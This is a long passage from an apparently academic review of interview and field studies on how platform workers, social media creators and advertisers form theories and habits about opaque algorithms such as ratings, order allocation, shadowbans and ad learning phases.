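Other tricks in Yogyakarta clearly worked. BA kept two accounts open while he waited, and when one received an order he switched the other off until he finished the job. By working from dawn until 10 p.m. he could earn 700,000 rupiah ($50) a day, almost twice his usual income. During the pandemic Gojek paid a daily bonus of 65,000 rupiah per account, and Ms. S collected two by working under two names. Some drivers installed modified apps, known as ghost accounts, that reported a false location, so a driver could sit at home and appear to be working. All these tricks broke Gojek's rules. A driver might nearly double his income with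 a second account and also pay for a therapy that may do nothing. The first habit is adaptive and the second may be superstitious, so it is safer to apply these terms to habits than to people.

Companies have most reason to stop the tricks that work. After Gojek began checking drivers' faces, one driver was left with three accounts he couldn't use. In *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) interviewed 37 managers of food and grocery delivery platforms about how they notice, interpret and respond to workers' tactics. The researchers ask whether workers end up strengthening the systems they are trying to resist. A trick that costs the company money may last only until a manager notices it, but nobody has a reason to stop a driver from restarting the app. Over the years, a drivers' chat group could therefore accumulate useless advice even if its members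 were good at spotting what works.

### Freelancers under a hidden rating

A large freelance platform for software engineers, designers and data analysts replaced a rating that people understood with one they didn't, whereas the rules in Yogyakarta were obscure from the start. In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) followed the platform's freelancers for more than three years through interviews, archives and his observations as a registered user.

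A transparent rating lets freelancers predict how much a bad review will lower it. On FindWork, Cameron and Rahman's name for one such platform, clients scored each project from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, such as quality and meeting deadlines. The platform averaged these scores and displayed an overall rating for the past six months. If every project counts equally, a freelancer with nine perfect scores who gets a 4 on the tenth project will fall to 4.9.

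Nearly everyone on the platform Rahman studied had close to five stars under the old rating, so it didn't help clients choose. The platform introduced the opaque rating to separate freelancers more clearly and make scores harder to manipulate. In a summary for the Marxist Sociology Blog, Rahman writes that when a project ended, some people's scores went up, some stayed the same, and others went down though the freelancers had noticed nothing wrong. Freelancers couldn't appeal or find out more. Those who thought they had worked out the formula had trouble confirming it, because the algorithm would change or colleagues would report the opposite experience. One of the most successful freelancers compared the rating to getting a grade without knowing the criteria, and asked, "how are you supposed to improve?"

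Their difficulty was partly statistical. Suppose a freelancer's score rises after 60% of long contracts but only 40% of short ones, which is a large difference. The freelancer would need about 94 contracts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. At two contracts a month, that would take nearly eight years, and the platform would have to keep the same formula throughout.

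Rahman found two kinds of reaction. Some freelancers experimented with different types of project and lengths of contract. Others tried to protect their scores by doing less on the platform, either turning down new clients or taking existing ones elsewhere. How people reacted depended on how much they relied on the platform for income and whether their scores had fallen, not just on how well they were doing. Some who relied on the platform and whose scores had fallen tried to persuade clients to pay them outside it, even though the platform could suspend them for this. Those who relied on it less looked for work elsewhere, but no other platform offered the same access to clients.

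Turning down new clients can be a sensible precaution for a freelancer with an excellent score, even if it looks like helplessness. If each new project may raise or lower the score for unknown reasons, the freelancer has little to gain and a lot to lose. Taking fewer projects also leaves the freelancer with less evidence about how the rating works. But Rahman saw both reactions among people with high scores and people with low ones, so protecting a high score can't explain every case. Learned helplessness is a more plausible explanation when a low scorer withdraws, because they have less to protect. Rahman couldn't diagnose it, though, without knowing what raised the score, which only the company knew.

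Rahman calls this form of control an "invisible cage", in which workers can't predict the criteria for success or when they will change. In a later study by Rahman and others, which Cameron and her co-authors quote, freelancers complained that the platform treated them as "lab-rat freelancers" by experimenting with their ratings and pay. If a platform assigns people to such experiments at random, a freelancer's score can fall for reasons unrelated to her work. The harder she then looks for a mistake of her own, the more likely she is to blame something that didn't cause the drop.

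### Precautions and their costs

*Pacifying the Algorithm* (Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch, 2020) analyzed 12,294 comments from an online community of freelancers on platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. To satisfy mechanisms they assumed the platform used, the freelancers charged less than they thought their work was worth, stayed "under the radar", contacted fewer clients and restrained their emotions. The paper calls this "anticipatory compliance" and points out that freelancers who comply in advance help to create the algorithm's power over them.

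Suspensions are rare, so these precautions nearly always seem to work. A freelancer who has never argued with a client gets no evidence about whether arguing is dangerous.

Underpricing is the easiest of these precautions to evaluate. Suppose a freelancer who could earn $3,000 a month charges 10% less because she thinks it will stop the platform from closing her account, and that losing the account would cost her $6,000. The discount costs $300 a month, so to pay for itself it has to cut her monthly risk of losing the account by five percentage points. That is impossible if the risk was only 2% a month. The discount might still be worthwhile, though not for the reason she believes, because clients who pay less may leave better reviews.

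Forum advice mixes reassurance with specific claims. When Emma G (2019) asked for help on Upwork's forum, apparently because her success score stood at 67%, one freelancer told her to keep working and not to dwell on one bad review, while admitting that she didn't fully understand the score herself. Another warned that giving a client a refund would turn a mediocre result into a bad one, a claim Upwork could easily confirm or deny. If true, this warning is much more useful than the reassurance, but if false, it is much more harmful because it discourages freelancers from refunding unhappy clients.

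Airbnb hosts have similar worries. Shagun Jhaver and two Airbnb employees, Yoni Karpfen and Judd Antin, interviewed 15 of them for a 2018 study. According to Airbnb's summary, *Understanding Double Negotiations in Algorithmic Evaluations*, the study found that hosts have to satisfy both their guests and an algorithm they only partly understand. Some hosts felt anxious because they couldn't tell how the algorithm evaluated them and had little control over it. Most of the 15 worried about where their listings appeared in search results, according to an essay quoted in Belshaw's *Algorithmic Anxiety*.

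Marketoonist (2022) recounts that some Airbnb hosts logged in repeatedly throughout the day or falsely marked their homes as "child safe". Logging in could be a superstition, unless Airbnb rewards hosts for being active. The false label might well work, because it could bring the listing to families who search for child-safe homes, but the anxious host would then be putting those families' children at risk.

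Some hosts lose bookings for reasons that no ritual could change. Medvedeva (2025), in *The Platform-Enabled Durability of Colonial Racial Capitalism*, studied Black hosts in two majority-Black wards of Washington, DC. Guests who said they felt "unsafe" there gave the homes low scores for location, which lowered the overall ratings and reduced the hosts' visibility and bookings. A host in one of these wards can improve the towels and the welcome, but not the location. If she stops trying to raise her location score, she isn't showing learned helplessness, because she has correctly understood that the score is outside her control.

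### Who is thought to be deciding

Employees normally form beliefs about what they and their employer owe each other, which management researchers call a psychological contract. *Anthropomorphising the Algorithm*, by Sherman, Rousseau and colleagues (2025), proposes that people who deal only with an app may form such a contract with the algorithm itself. They would do this by attributing intentions and obligations to it, using the same ability that lets people infer one another's goals and beliefs. The proposal is not based on new interviews. The researchers found ten papers on psychological contracts in this kind of work, none of which examined how a worker might come to form one with an algorithm.

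In 2022 the Finnish delivery company Wolt published a report on its algorithms, and Kayser-Bril (2022), in *Wolt*, asked three couriers in Denmark, Germany and Slovakia whether the report matched their experience. "Sometimes I have the feeling that the algorithm likes me, sometimes not so much", said a courier in Berlin who had worked for Wolt for ten months. He suspected that colleagues who complained about low earnings got fewer orders from the algorithm because they were lazy and drove slowly. Another courier was convinced that customer ratings and late deliveries affected his orders.

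Wolt says it assigns orders using only the courier's location and type of vehicle, not a ranking or rating. Kayser-Bril's organization, AlgorithmWatch, could not verify this. But even if Wolt's statement is true, the Berlin courier could be right about the slow riders. A courier who takes 40 minutes over each delivery is free for a new order less often than one who takes 25, so the slow rider will get fewer orders per hour even without a rule against slowness. The Berlin courier would then have noticed a real pattern but attributed it to a judgment that no person or machine had made. This mistake matters because it leads him to blame his colleagues.

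In India, by contrast, many of the gig workers interviewed for *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) thought that the app only carried out decisions made by people. Kumar and Narayanan interviewed 16 workers in Bengaluru and the Delhi region, along with 21 executives, business leaders and worker advocates. Asked who decided on orders, pay and incentives, workers named a supervisor, a team leader, a store manager or "a team in Bangalore". One had heard of AI but said that his company didn't use it.

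This belief is at least half right, because people at the company choose the pay rates and write the rules that the software applies. Kumar and Narayanan present it as a misunderstanding, since software allocates the work. The belief can also be more useful than the Berlin courier's, because it gives workers somebody to complain to. During the fieldwork, delivery workers in Delhi went on strike over pay cuts, and the company raised their pay.

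The Indian workers noticed some faults more easily than others. Platforms ask workers for selfies to check that they are in uniform and haven't lent their accounts to someone else. One worker was penalized for not wearing the company T-shirt after sending a photograph of himself in it. Another said that a friend sometimes worked under his name without being caught. Both could tell that the system had failed to do what its developers intended because they knew the right answer. Couriers for Wolt likewise noticed when the app occasionally sent them to the farther of two deliveries first.

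Order allocation is different because a worker doesn't know which orders she should have received. Kumar and Narayanan heard a suspicion that platforms slow down orders just before a worker reaches a bonus. That could be deliberate, but workers also watch the clock most closely when they are one order short, and many get near the target at the end of a shift, when demand may be falling anyway. Separating these explanations would require a comparison with workers who were waiting at the same time and place but weren't close to a bonus.

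One Indian worker had never opened the parts of the app that showed his acceptance rate and how often he finished on time. Those figures alone wouldn't have revealed the rules, but they are a good place to start for a worker who thinks that refusing orders is hurting him.

### Choice, skill and lenient control

Drivers in Cameron's earlier research, quoted in *Selling the self*, described platform work as a source of dignity and pride. Cameron and her co-authors take such feelings seriously but call them one side of a "platform paradox", in which people feel like independent entrepreneurs while the platform still controls them. They note that workers may develop real skills, such as predicting when Uber's prices will rise, that are worth little on any other platform. A sense of skill could also be an illusion of control. Uber's pay records could help settle this by showing whether drivers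 who feel skilled earn more per hour.

Some of the workers' skill is clearly real. Cameron and Rahman compared ride-hailing with freelance work in a study that included 189 interviews. They found that workers had the most freedom to resist before a job began, because customers watched and rated them once it was under way. Rahman told Kellogg Insight that workers had "taken steps to figure out how to avoid bad customers". Workers can also learn well at this stage because they can try things and see the results quickly.

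Cameron and Rahman also cite a report about Amazon delivery drivers who hung their phones in trees near distribution centers. The matching software favored drivers who were close by, and a phone in a tree made its owner appear closer. An observer who judged habits by their strangeness would have mistaken this one for a ritual, and would probably have mistaken account therapy for maintenance.

In *Working with Wolt*, an ethnographic study, Kusk and Bossen (2022) describe the company's algorithmic management as "lenient". The experience of the three couriers who spoke to Kayser-Bril suggests why a courier might agree. They could easily reach Wolt's support staff and see how the company calculated their pay, although they distrusted its account of who gets the orders. People who can get an answer and predict their pay have less need for rituals and less reason to give up.

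Not everyone who works for Wolt gets this leniency. Szabó (2025) did fieldwork in Budapest for a thesis between January and April of that year and found that Wolt was relying on migrant workers and leaving their management to intermediary companies, or fleets, which controlled them more tightly. A Budapest courier may therefore be managed more by a fleet owner than by an algorithm.

*The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy* (van Doorn, 2024) draws on five years of research into food delivery and cleaning in Amsterdam, Berlin and New York. Van Doorn questions the habit of treating algorithms as the main source of insecurity, and looks instead at how workers manage risk. Much of this literature is open to a related doubt, because a researcher who asks about the algorithm will hear a lot about it, even from people who had been more worried about their visa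 or their rent.

### The people who had already left

Researchers mostly interview people who are still working. According to *Selling the self*, the typical Uber driver stays for less than six months, so the people who give up soonest are the hardest to find. Suppose half of all new drivers leave after three months and the other half after two years. On any given day, those who leave early will make up only 11% of the drivers on the road. Researchers who interview working drivers will therefore find too many rituals and too little withdrawal, since a driver who concluded that nothing helped has probably gone. Forum samples can also be skewed, because freelancers with a falling score have more reason to post than others, and a few people may have written many of the 12,294 comments.

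Small samples also make it hard to say how common a habit is. Even if Kumar and Narayanan had drawn their 16 workers at random from all gig workers in the two cities, and none had mentioned a particular ritual, as many as 17% of the cities' gig workers could still practice it. Because researchers choose interviewees for what they can explain, the interviews can show that account therapy exists but can't reliably show how many customers it has.

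An interview with someone who has quit may not reveal why. Starcevic (2025), in *Global capital in local context*, interviewed 53 food couriers in Croatia and Serbia, where public protest and lawsuits against platforms are rare. She attributes this to algorithmic control, subcontracting and weak institutions, which together push couriers toward individual responses. A courier there who doesn't complain may be resigned or helpless. A fieldworker could find out which by seeing whether she would use a working complaints office, but can't provide one.

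The trade in Yogyakarta accounts gives some evidence of drivers who left. One man resold an account for 3 million rupiah, about twice what its first owner had sold it for, and he had bought some of his stock from drivers who no longer used their accounts. Therapists and resellers could tell Mustika and Savirani how they revived a quiet account. The first owner might have told them how long he had tried before he stopped, and whether anything he tried had made a difference.

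## Interviews with social media creators

A driver in Yogyakarta whose account stopped getting orders could pay a therapist to revive it. Creators whose views fall usually start by asking other creators whether it has happened to them too. Unlike couriers, they can also ask their audience what the platform has been showing them. Because creators talk about this so much, interviewers have been able to learn how a theory about an algorithm starts, who passes it on and how people act on it.

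### Algorithmic gossip

In *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, Bishop (2019) studied British beauty vloggers, who film themselves talking about makeup and their lives. She followed more than 30 of them online between 2015 and 2018 and interviewed ten vloggers and nine people from the industry, such as talent agents. She uses *algorithmic gossip* to mean the theories and strategies that vloggers work out together and share in private chats, closed Facebook groups and public posts.

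Astrid, one of the vloggers, said that she and her friends ask each other, "are you having a terrible week too?" If the friends say yes, she can blame the platform rather than her last video. The comparison is sensible, but it works only if friends having a good week also answer. Suppose 30 vloggers share a group and each has a bad week one time in four by chance. In an ordinary week, seven or eight will be doing badly, and if only they reply, it will look as if YouTube has changed something.

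Screenshots of what a platform delivered are better evidence than users' memories of it. YouTube used to put every new video in the subscription box of everyone who followed the channel, but around the end of 2017 vloggers began to suspect that an algorithm was now choosing. Carly Rowena polled her Instagram followers, who had to answer from memory, on whether her latest video had appeared in their boxes. Rachel Levin asked her fans for screenshots of their boxes as they had looked at noon that day, and received 41. Because the old rule had no exceptions, one screenshot with a video missing would have been enough to show that it no longer held. But 41 screenshots from the keenest fans would be weak evidence for or against most theories about algorithms, which concern how often something happens.

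Bishop argues that researchers should allow gossip as proof of how algorithms work, but it seems more useful as a source of hypotheses. Grace Victory, a mixed-race vlogger, pointed out that most of the top 50 YouTubers were white and suggested that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers from one white creator to the next. An audit could test this by following the recommendations. The top 50 could also be mostly white because viewers prefer white creators, or because white creators gained an early lead and kept it.

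The closed groups make this kind of bias harder to notice because some admit only vloggers who are already successful. If YouTube's software holds some creators back, those creators are unlikely to be members, so members who compare experiences will find nothing wrong.

### Advice for sale

Creators sometimes pay for gossip about platform changes. The Internet Creators Guild, an organization for professional creators, charged members $75 to $500 a year and gave them a "Platform Changelog", a digest of changes that other creators had noticed but YouTube had not confirmed. Lucy, who had been a student when the guild started, told Bishop that she couldn't afford to join and so knew nothing about algorithm changes.

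Bishop has also studied self-styled experts who sell creators advice about the algorithm. An adviser can build a reputation without being right. If 20 of 100 clients would have grown anyway, the adviser can claim them as successes and tell the other 80 that they didn't post consistently enough.

In *Constructing Algorithmic Authority*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese agencies that train and manage live-streamers, who perform on video and live mostly on gifts from viewers. They spent nine months on fieldwork and interviewed 44 people, including former streamers and agency staff. Among themselves, managers treated the platforms' algorithms as volatile and thought in probabilities, but they told streamers that the algorithms were transparent, fair and responsive to effort. Streamers took the blame for bad results and put more money and work into equipment, skills and routines.

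Hiroto's students also did better when he told them that success depended on skill, but in his experiment the knob did stop the noise. An agency that tells its streamers that success under a volatile algorithm depends on skill gets more work from them whether or not they benefit from it.

### How much a theory explains

DeVito ranks folk theories from bare awareness that an algorithm is at work to a structural model of how its parts produce a result. When the vlogger Tanya Burr complained that she makes videos she loves "and then the YouTube algorithm messes it up", she expressed little more than awareness. A creator who believes that YouTube rewards beauty videos has also named a cause, but hasn't explained how it works.

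For *Platform governance at the margins*, Duffy and Meisner (2022) interviewed 30 creators, most of them from marginalized groups or working in stigmatized genres. One of them, Sabrina, who posts about body positivity, had heard of a bot that measures the ratio of skin to clothing in a photograph. She reasoned that such a bot would penalize larger people because they show more skin.

Sabrina's more detailed theory may still be wrong, but it can be tested. It predicts that long sleeves would help her and that the bot would also penalize a thin model in a bikini. Burr's complaint can't be tested this way because it fits anything that might happen to her videos.

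### Rituals and what they assume

Two studies describe many of the habits that such theories produce. In *Dialing it Back*, Kojah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight creators, including pole dancers, plus-size people and LGBTQ people, seven of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. In *Why Can’t Black Women Just Be?*, Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten Black women and non-binary people who post on TikTok. The table combines habits from these studies with some that Duffy and Meisner recorded.

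| Habit | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the right hour to post | Timing affects how far a post travels |
| Posting at least once a day | The algorithm rewards frequency |
| Writing "seggs" for sex or "unalive" for suicide | A filter looks for certain words and misses other spellings |
| Not using automatic captions | The filter reads captions but does not listen to the sound |
| Leaving out hashtags such as #AsianWomen | Some hashtags bring a penalty |
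| Deleting old posts | The platform judges an account by its history |
| Logging off for two or three days, then reposting something popular | Penalties fade while an account is quiet, and a success restores its standing |
| Posting a short video the day before an important picture | One post's success carries over to the next |

Coded spellings probably work best while they are new. Once enough people write "unalive", whoever maintains the filter can add it to the list, and software that learns from examples may detect it without a list. Creators will be slow to notice when a code stops working because, as with the freelancers' precautions, punishment is rare with or without it.

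Daily posting can look effective even if the algorithm ignores frequency. If each video has a one in ten chance of taking off, a creator who posts 20 videos a month has an 88% chance of at least one hit, while one who posts five has a 41% chance. Posting more does bring the busier creator more hits, but she would be wrong to conclude from this that the algorithm rewards frequent posting. That mistake would matter if she rushed out weak videos to keep up a streak. In a public exchange that Bishop quotes, one vlogger worried that she had chosen quantity over quality. Another reassured her that, according to "the YouTube playbook", the algorithm rewards 15 minutes of content a week.

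Some of the creators in the study by Williams and colleagues noticed that their videos did better when they wore false lashes or had freshly done hair. One suspected that straight hair and wigs did better than braids. Their videos were about graduate school, sports and current events, so their looks were irrelevant to the content. If the pattern is real, wearing lashes is an adaptive way to get views, whether TikTok's software is biased toward them or only reflects viewers' tastes. The cause matters more to someone who wants to complain, because TikTok could retrain biased software but would have to decide to counteract viewers' tastes.

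Jeet, a gaming creator, thought TikTok began showing his videos to more people as soon as he bleached his hair, but added that the videos might just have been better. Becca, a sex worker, belonged to a group that ran its pictures through a Google tool that estimates how likely software is to flag an image as adult content. The tool isn't Instagram's or TikTok's, but software trained for the same purpose may well give similar results, so this is an easy and fairly good test.

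Becca also takes a precaution that doesn't depend on any theory of how the filter works. She keeps the link to her paid work on Twitter and sends her TikTok and Instagram followers there. A participant in the study by Kojah and colleagues went further and put her link on a separate, expendable account. If Instagram deletes accounts with such links, it will delete that one and not her main account.

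### Testing for a shadowban

Several of these habits are meant to prevent or lift a shadowban, a word that has gained many meanings. In 2001, moderators of the web forum Something Awful began secretly limiting the reach of troublemakers. According to the essay *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem*, people now use the word for the many ways platforms hide or demote posts without notice. Some of these practices are much easier to check for than others.

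| What "shadowban" may mean | How a creator could check |
|---|---|
| Nobody but the author can see the post | Ask a friend to open the profile |
| The post is missing from search or hashtag pages | Ask several friends to search for it |
| The platform no longer recommends the account to strangers | See whether nearly all views come from followers |
| The algorithm ranks the post lower than it otherwise would | No reliable check from a single account |

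Savolainen (2022), in *The shadow banning controversy*, treats the shadowban as *algorithmic folklore*, beliefs and stories that spread informally and may conflict with official accounts. She analyzed Reddit discussions about Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. In her doctoral dissertation, *Who is the algorithm?* (2023), she explains that the users disagreed about what "shadowban" meant and whether the practice existed. Some thought that posts went unseen simply because they were poor. Savolainen could not settle who was right because nobody knows how many views a post would have had without the suspected ban.

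Many creators judge whether they have been shadowbanned by comparing new posts with their earlier ones. In a survey cited in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026), the most common way users diagnosed their own shadowban was a drop in engagement (44%), followed by checking from a second account (42%). But engagement can fall sharply by chance. A creator who posts 20 videos a month, each with a one in ten chance of taking off, will have no hits in about one month out of eight. If hits normally bring in most of her views, that month will look like a ban.

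Delmonaco, Mayworm and colleagues studied how marginalized users try to prove a shadowban, in research that the University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* (2024) summarizes. They found that users develop theories together, test one another's suspicions and report back. Some treated a gap in views between two comparable posts as definitive proof, which is too strong a conclusion for the reason just given. Checking together works better when someone else can see directly whether a post is there. One creator in the study by Williams and colleagues asked other creators to open her page, and they couldn't see her content, which is good evidence that something was hiding it. Asking friends whether a post turned up in their feeds gives much weaker evidence, because if an ordinary post reaches one follower in five, there is a 33% chance that none of five friends will have seen it.

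One diarist in the study by Kojah and colleagues tagged posts with a hashtag of their own. When their most popular posts appeared at the bottom of the hashtag's page, below other people's reposts, the diarist concluded that Instagram was demoting them and stopped posting for two to four days. The hashtag is a clever test because it compares posts on one page at one moment, though the page might sort partly by date. The break is less convincing as a remedy, because the diarist could only find out whether it shortens a ban by posting through some of the suspected bans and comparing how long they lasted.

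Precautions can also cause the drop in engagement they are meant to prevent. Another participant told Kojah and colleagues that when she "dialed down" whatever might attract censorship, her posts got fewer likes because they caught fewer people's attention. A creator who takes such a drop as proof of a ban will tone down her posts further.

Comparing notes can also persuade creators that a platform is not singling them out. One participant, P1, decided that Instagram was not shadowbanning her after other artists shared figures showing that still pictures were doing worse for everyone.

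### Black box gaslighting

Gillespie reports in *Do Not Recommend* (2022) that many platforms now reduce the visibility of content that comes close to breaking their rules, and that YouTube and Facebook have acknowledged this most clearly, in what they call "borderline content" policies. Yet Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said "Shadowbanning is not a thing" in 2020.

Cotter used Mosseri's words as the title of a study, *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, for which she interviewed 17 Instagram influencers and read their posts, blogs and videos. To gaslight people is to make them doubt what they have correctly perceived. Cotter's argument about *black box gaslighting* runs roughly as follows:

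1. Only the platform can see inside its algorithm, so people treat it as the authority on what the algorithm does.
2. When the platform denies a practice, users lose confidence in what they have observed, even if they observed it correctly.
3. Other people then take the users' criticism less seriously, and the platform doesn't have to answer it.

An earlier report by Hacking//Hustling proposed the term "platform gaslighting". The Daily Dot's *Report says shadowbanning is real* quotes its definition, which covers platforms' denials of practices "which certain users know to be true". That definition assumes the users are right, which is in dispute. Cotter's version is better because it concerns the unequal authority of platforms and users.

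Bishop's interviews on YouTube support the first step of the argument. One well-known vlogger said that YouTube denies that algorithm changes happen, even when vloggers send screenshots. Are (2026) notes in *Sexy jail and performative transparency* that Instagram often suggested users were blaming the platform for their own boring posts. The Reddit users who told others that their posts were just poor made the same argument as Instagram.

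The second step is harder to support with interviews. Sabrina told Duffy and Meisner that Instagram's denials felt like "a lot of gaslighting", but she plainly hadn't believed them. Someone who had been persuaded would no longer have thought she was shadowbanned, so she wouldn't have answered a call for people with that experience. The third step, in which sponsors or journalists dismiss a creator because the company denies her claim, seems more plausible, and interviews with sponsors and journalists could test it.

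Some denials are true, but a creator can't tell which from her low figures. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that Instagram is hiding her posts. Instagram would certainly deny this if it were false, and suppose the company would also deny it nine times out of ten if it were true. After hearing the denial, she should lower her estimate only slightly, to 47%. Cotter is right that such a statement doesn't deserve the authority people give it. By the same reasoning, a creator is also wrong to treat the denial as a sign of a cover-up.

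A denial of shadowbanning can also be true under one definition and false under another. A newspaper column that Prasashan republished suggests that Mosseri was using an older definition, under which a platform picks particular accounts to mute. Instagram could have muted no accounts this way and still have kept many posts out of its recommendations. It would be harder for Instagram to evade creators who asked whether it recommends their posts to people who don't follow them than those who asked whether it shadowbans.

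Companies may not know what their algorithms are doing either. In the University of Helsinki's *Who is visible on social media?* (2024), Savolainen said that platforms use many layers of models that keep learning, rather than a single algorithm, and that possibly nobody has a complete view of them. So a spokesperson could sincerely deny something that the software is doing.

When users accuse a company of hiding their accounts on purpose, the company can deny the intent and so dismiss a correct report of a fault that it would want to fix. *Making sense of glitches*, a study of how people who produce cultural content on Instagram understand the disappearance of accounts, notes that Instagram has blamed it on "technical glitches". If that was true, Instagram had no policy of hiding those accounts, but the users who said their accounts had vanished were still right. They had noticed that the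 system was misaligned, because it hid accounts its developers wanted to show.

Duffy and Meisner recount that the comedian Ziggi Tyler found TikTok's marketplace for creators and sponsors blocking the word "Black", including in the phrase "Black Lives Matter". TikTok apologized. Unlike a creator whose views have dropped, Tyler could show the fault on screen, and anyone could check his claim by typing the same words.

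Mayworm, one of Delmonaco's co-authors, told the University of Michigan School of Information that platforms should validate users' experiences "instead of denying that they suppress content". That would be fair to creators whose posts a platform has suppressed, but it would mislead the others, who might keep changing their work to escape a penalty that doesn't exist. Telling creators the status of each post would help both groups. Since December 2022, Instagram has shown users whether their posts are eligible for recommendation, and P1 liked being able to confirm that she hadn't missed anything. She said that on every other platform "it's purely guesswork".

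### The work of staying visible

Kojah and colleagues divide the unpaid work that creators do to avoid shadowbans into three kinds. Mental and emotional labor includes planning posts around unexplained rules. For example, a pole dancer reversed a move and changed her angle so that her crotch would not face the camera, and sometimes wore leggings, which made it harder to dance. Misdirected labor is work that creators do to influence the algorithm but that may have no effect, such as posting selfies. Community labor includes sharing statistics and promoting one another's posts during a suspected ban.

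This labor is misdirected only if it doesn't work, and Kojah and colleagues had no way to find out whether it does. Wearing leggings may well keep a video within TikTok's rules on nudity. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) encourages researchers to focus on users' beliefs instead of trying to identify the "truth". That is reasonable advice for describing what it is like to use TikTok, but researchers who follow it can't tell whether a creator has adapted or is superstitious.

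Creators can have good reason to spend time on precautions whose value they doubt. TikTok's creator fund required at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views, according to *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023). A creator with 105,000 views who lost a tenth of them would have fallen below the threshold and lost the whole payment. P1 asked about her habits, "Do these tactics work or are they just superstitious?" She said she didn't know, but kept them up because people think they make an account less vulnerable to random deletion. It was not superstitious of her to continue, since the habits took little effort and might have protected her account.

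The burdens are easier to establish than the benefits. A creator in the study by Williams and colleagues said that deciding whether to post in the morning or wait "creates this anxiety around posting". Another said she had impostor syndrome when a video she thought was good didn't spread. Liliana, an artist, told Duffy and Meisner that growing on social media requires "back-breaking stuff", including stories, short videos, constant tweets and several posts a day.

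### Giving up and leaving

Duffy and Meisner identify resignation as one of the creators' responses. Greg, a voice actor, said he got a violation notice nine times out of ten when he talked about race or politics on TikTok. He had learned to cut back on such posts "and not even really try anymore". If his estimate is roughly right, he was correct to expect violation notices for these posts, and nothing suggests that he gave up on other kinds. Lea, who posts about crystals and alternative healing on Instagram, said she could tell within minutes whether a post would succeed, as if its fate were "predetermined". Early figures could predict a post's success even if its fate were not predetermined. If Instagram first shows a post to a few people and uses their reaction to decide how widely to show it, the early figures will predict the final result, but a better post will still do better.

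Other creators kept contesting decisions. Eric, an artist, appealed every time Instagram removed one of his pictures, and won about half the time. Instagram had notified him of each removal and given him a way to appeal. Creators who suspect a shadowban usually get no notice and have no way to appeal, so the fact that they don't appeal is weak evidence of helplessness.

Some creators withdrew from part of a platform. A cosplayer told Williams and colleagues that she had stopped streaming live because viewers kept falsely reporting her for nudity. She blamed the viewers rather than the software, and stopped giving them live streams to report. Streamers in Xiao and colleagues' study often followed their agency's advice at first, but began to doubt it when the promised results didn't come. Some left the agency or the industry.

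That study is unusual in including people who had left. Williams and colleagues turned away 20 of their 30 applicants because those applicants had no experience of shadowbanning or had been making videos for less than six months. Kojah and colleagues accepted only people who believed that a platform had shadowbanned them in the past year, and Duffy and Meisner found some of their creators through the hashtag #shadowbanned. Nearly everyone interviewed believed in shadowbans, as expected from samples chosen this way, so the interviews can't show how common the belief is. They also leave out beginners who quit after a few weeks of low views, who may be the most likely to have given up too early. Creators whose posts a platform had hidden, but who never suspected it, would have had no reason to volunteer.

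P1 had almost entirely left TikTok, where her videos stayed at about 200 views each although she had more than 10,000 followers. She refused to misspell words such as "lesbian" and "autism", and thought this was probably why her account would never recover. She said posting had once been like playing a slot machine because a video would occasionally take off at random, but this no longer happened. Her withdrawal resembles learned helplessness, but she still posted a video every few months to see whether her reach had improved, so she would find out if TikTok started showing her work again.

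## Interviews and field experiments with advertisers

Advertisers have better ways to find out what a platform's software does than P1, who occasionally posted test videos on TikTok. They see daily figures for what they spent and sold, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gives them free tools for running experiments. Yet many hold firm beliefs about the software that they have never tested, which suggests that lack of data is not the only reason people form rituals. Even those who run experiments can draw the wrong conclusion, because the platform decides who sees each ad.

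### Decisions that moved to the platform

In a study that began in 2019, researchers held 110 interviews with 87 people who buy, sell or build digital advertising. They found that the largest platforms were taking over decisions these practitioners considered part of their skill, above all who should see an ad.

On Facebook or Instagram, an advertiser typically enters a goal, such as sales, and a budget. Meta's software then chooses the people and sets the bid for each chance to show them the ad. By 2020, more than 90% of British advertisers on Facebook used automated bidding that did not let them set a maximum bid. In one of Meta's newer automated campaigns for apps, advertisers also can't choose an audience by gender or interests. One of the researchers had run many successful Facebook campaigns without knowing what kind of auction her ads were competing in.

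Some practitioners were content with this. One, whose agency specialized in search ads, had long believed its staff could set better bids than Google's system, but now thought the system was better. Another was uneasy because "we get surprises all the time", and admitted to not looking closely enough to tell whether the system or the audience had caused them.

The platforms also supply much of the evidence that ads work. A piece of code on a shop's website reports purchases to Meta, which matches them with the ads it has shown. Since 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and interviewees thought that only about a fifth of users agree, so Meta now estimates many of the sales it used to count. A shop owner who checks how many candles her ads sold is therefore relying partly on an estimate by the company that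 sold her the ads.

Advertisers have sometimes regained control over a decision. In 2019 Facebook planned to make all advertisers use a feature that automatically divides a budget among audiences, but dropped the plan after a backlash. In 2023 a small company, Adalytics, alleged that Google was placing search ads on pornographic sites and sites under US sanctions. Google replied that very few sites were a problem, but let advertisers opt out. In both cases the critics could point to a specific compulsory setting or list of websites, as Ziggi Tyler could point to TikTok's blocked word.

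### The learning phase

A new campaign on Meta usually starts with the label "Learning", which means the software is still working out whom to show the ads to. According to Meta's *Understanding and optimizing your ad campaign*, the campaign stabilizes after at least 50 events, such as purchases, within seven days, and changing the ads or their settings can restart the learning period. Google describes a similar period for its automated bidding in *Duration of the learning period for campaigns and what affects it*.

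Jon Loomer, who writes and podcasts about Meta's ads, says many advertisers have "run in fear" from the "learning phase" label. In *The Learning Phase Is Just a Label* (2025), he calls the fear unnecessary, but he used to share it. In an older post, he described editing a profitable campaign, watching its results collapse and being "so mad at myself for making the change". He also suggested briefly switching a paused campaign back on once a week, because a seven-day pause would restart the learning phase. In *Do Not Touch a Facebook Ad That's Working*, he claimed that virtually every advertiser could tell of a minor change that made great results disappear. Some of the 87 practitioners were also cautious, including one who left new campaigns alone for "at least one good week".

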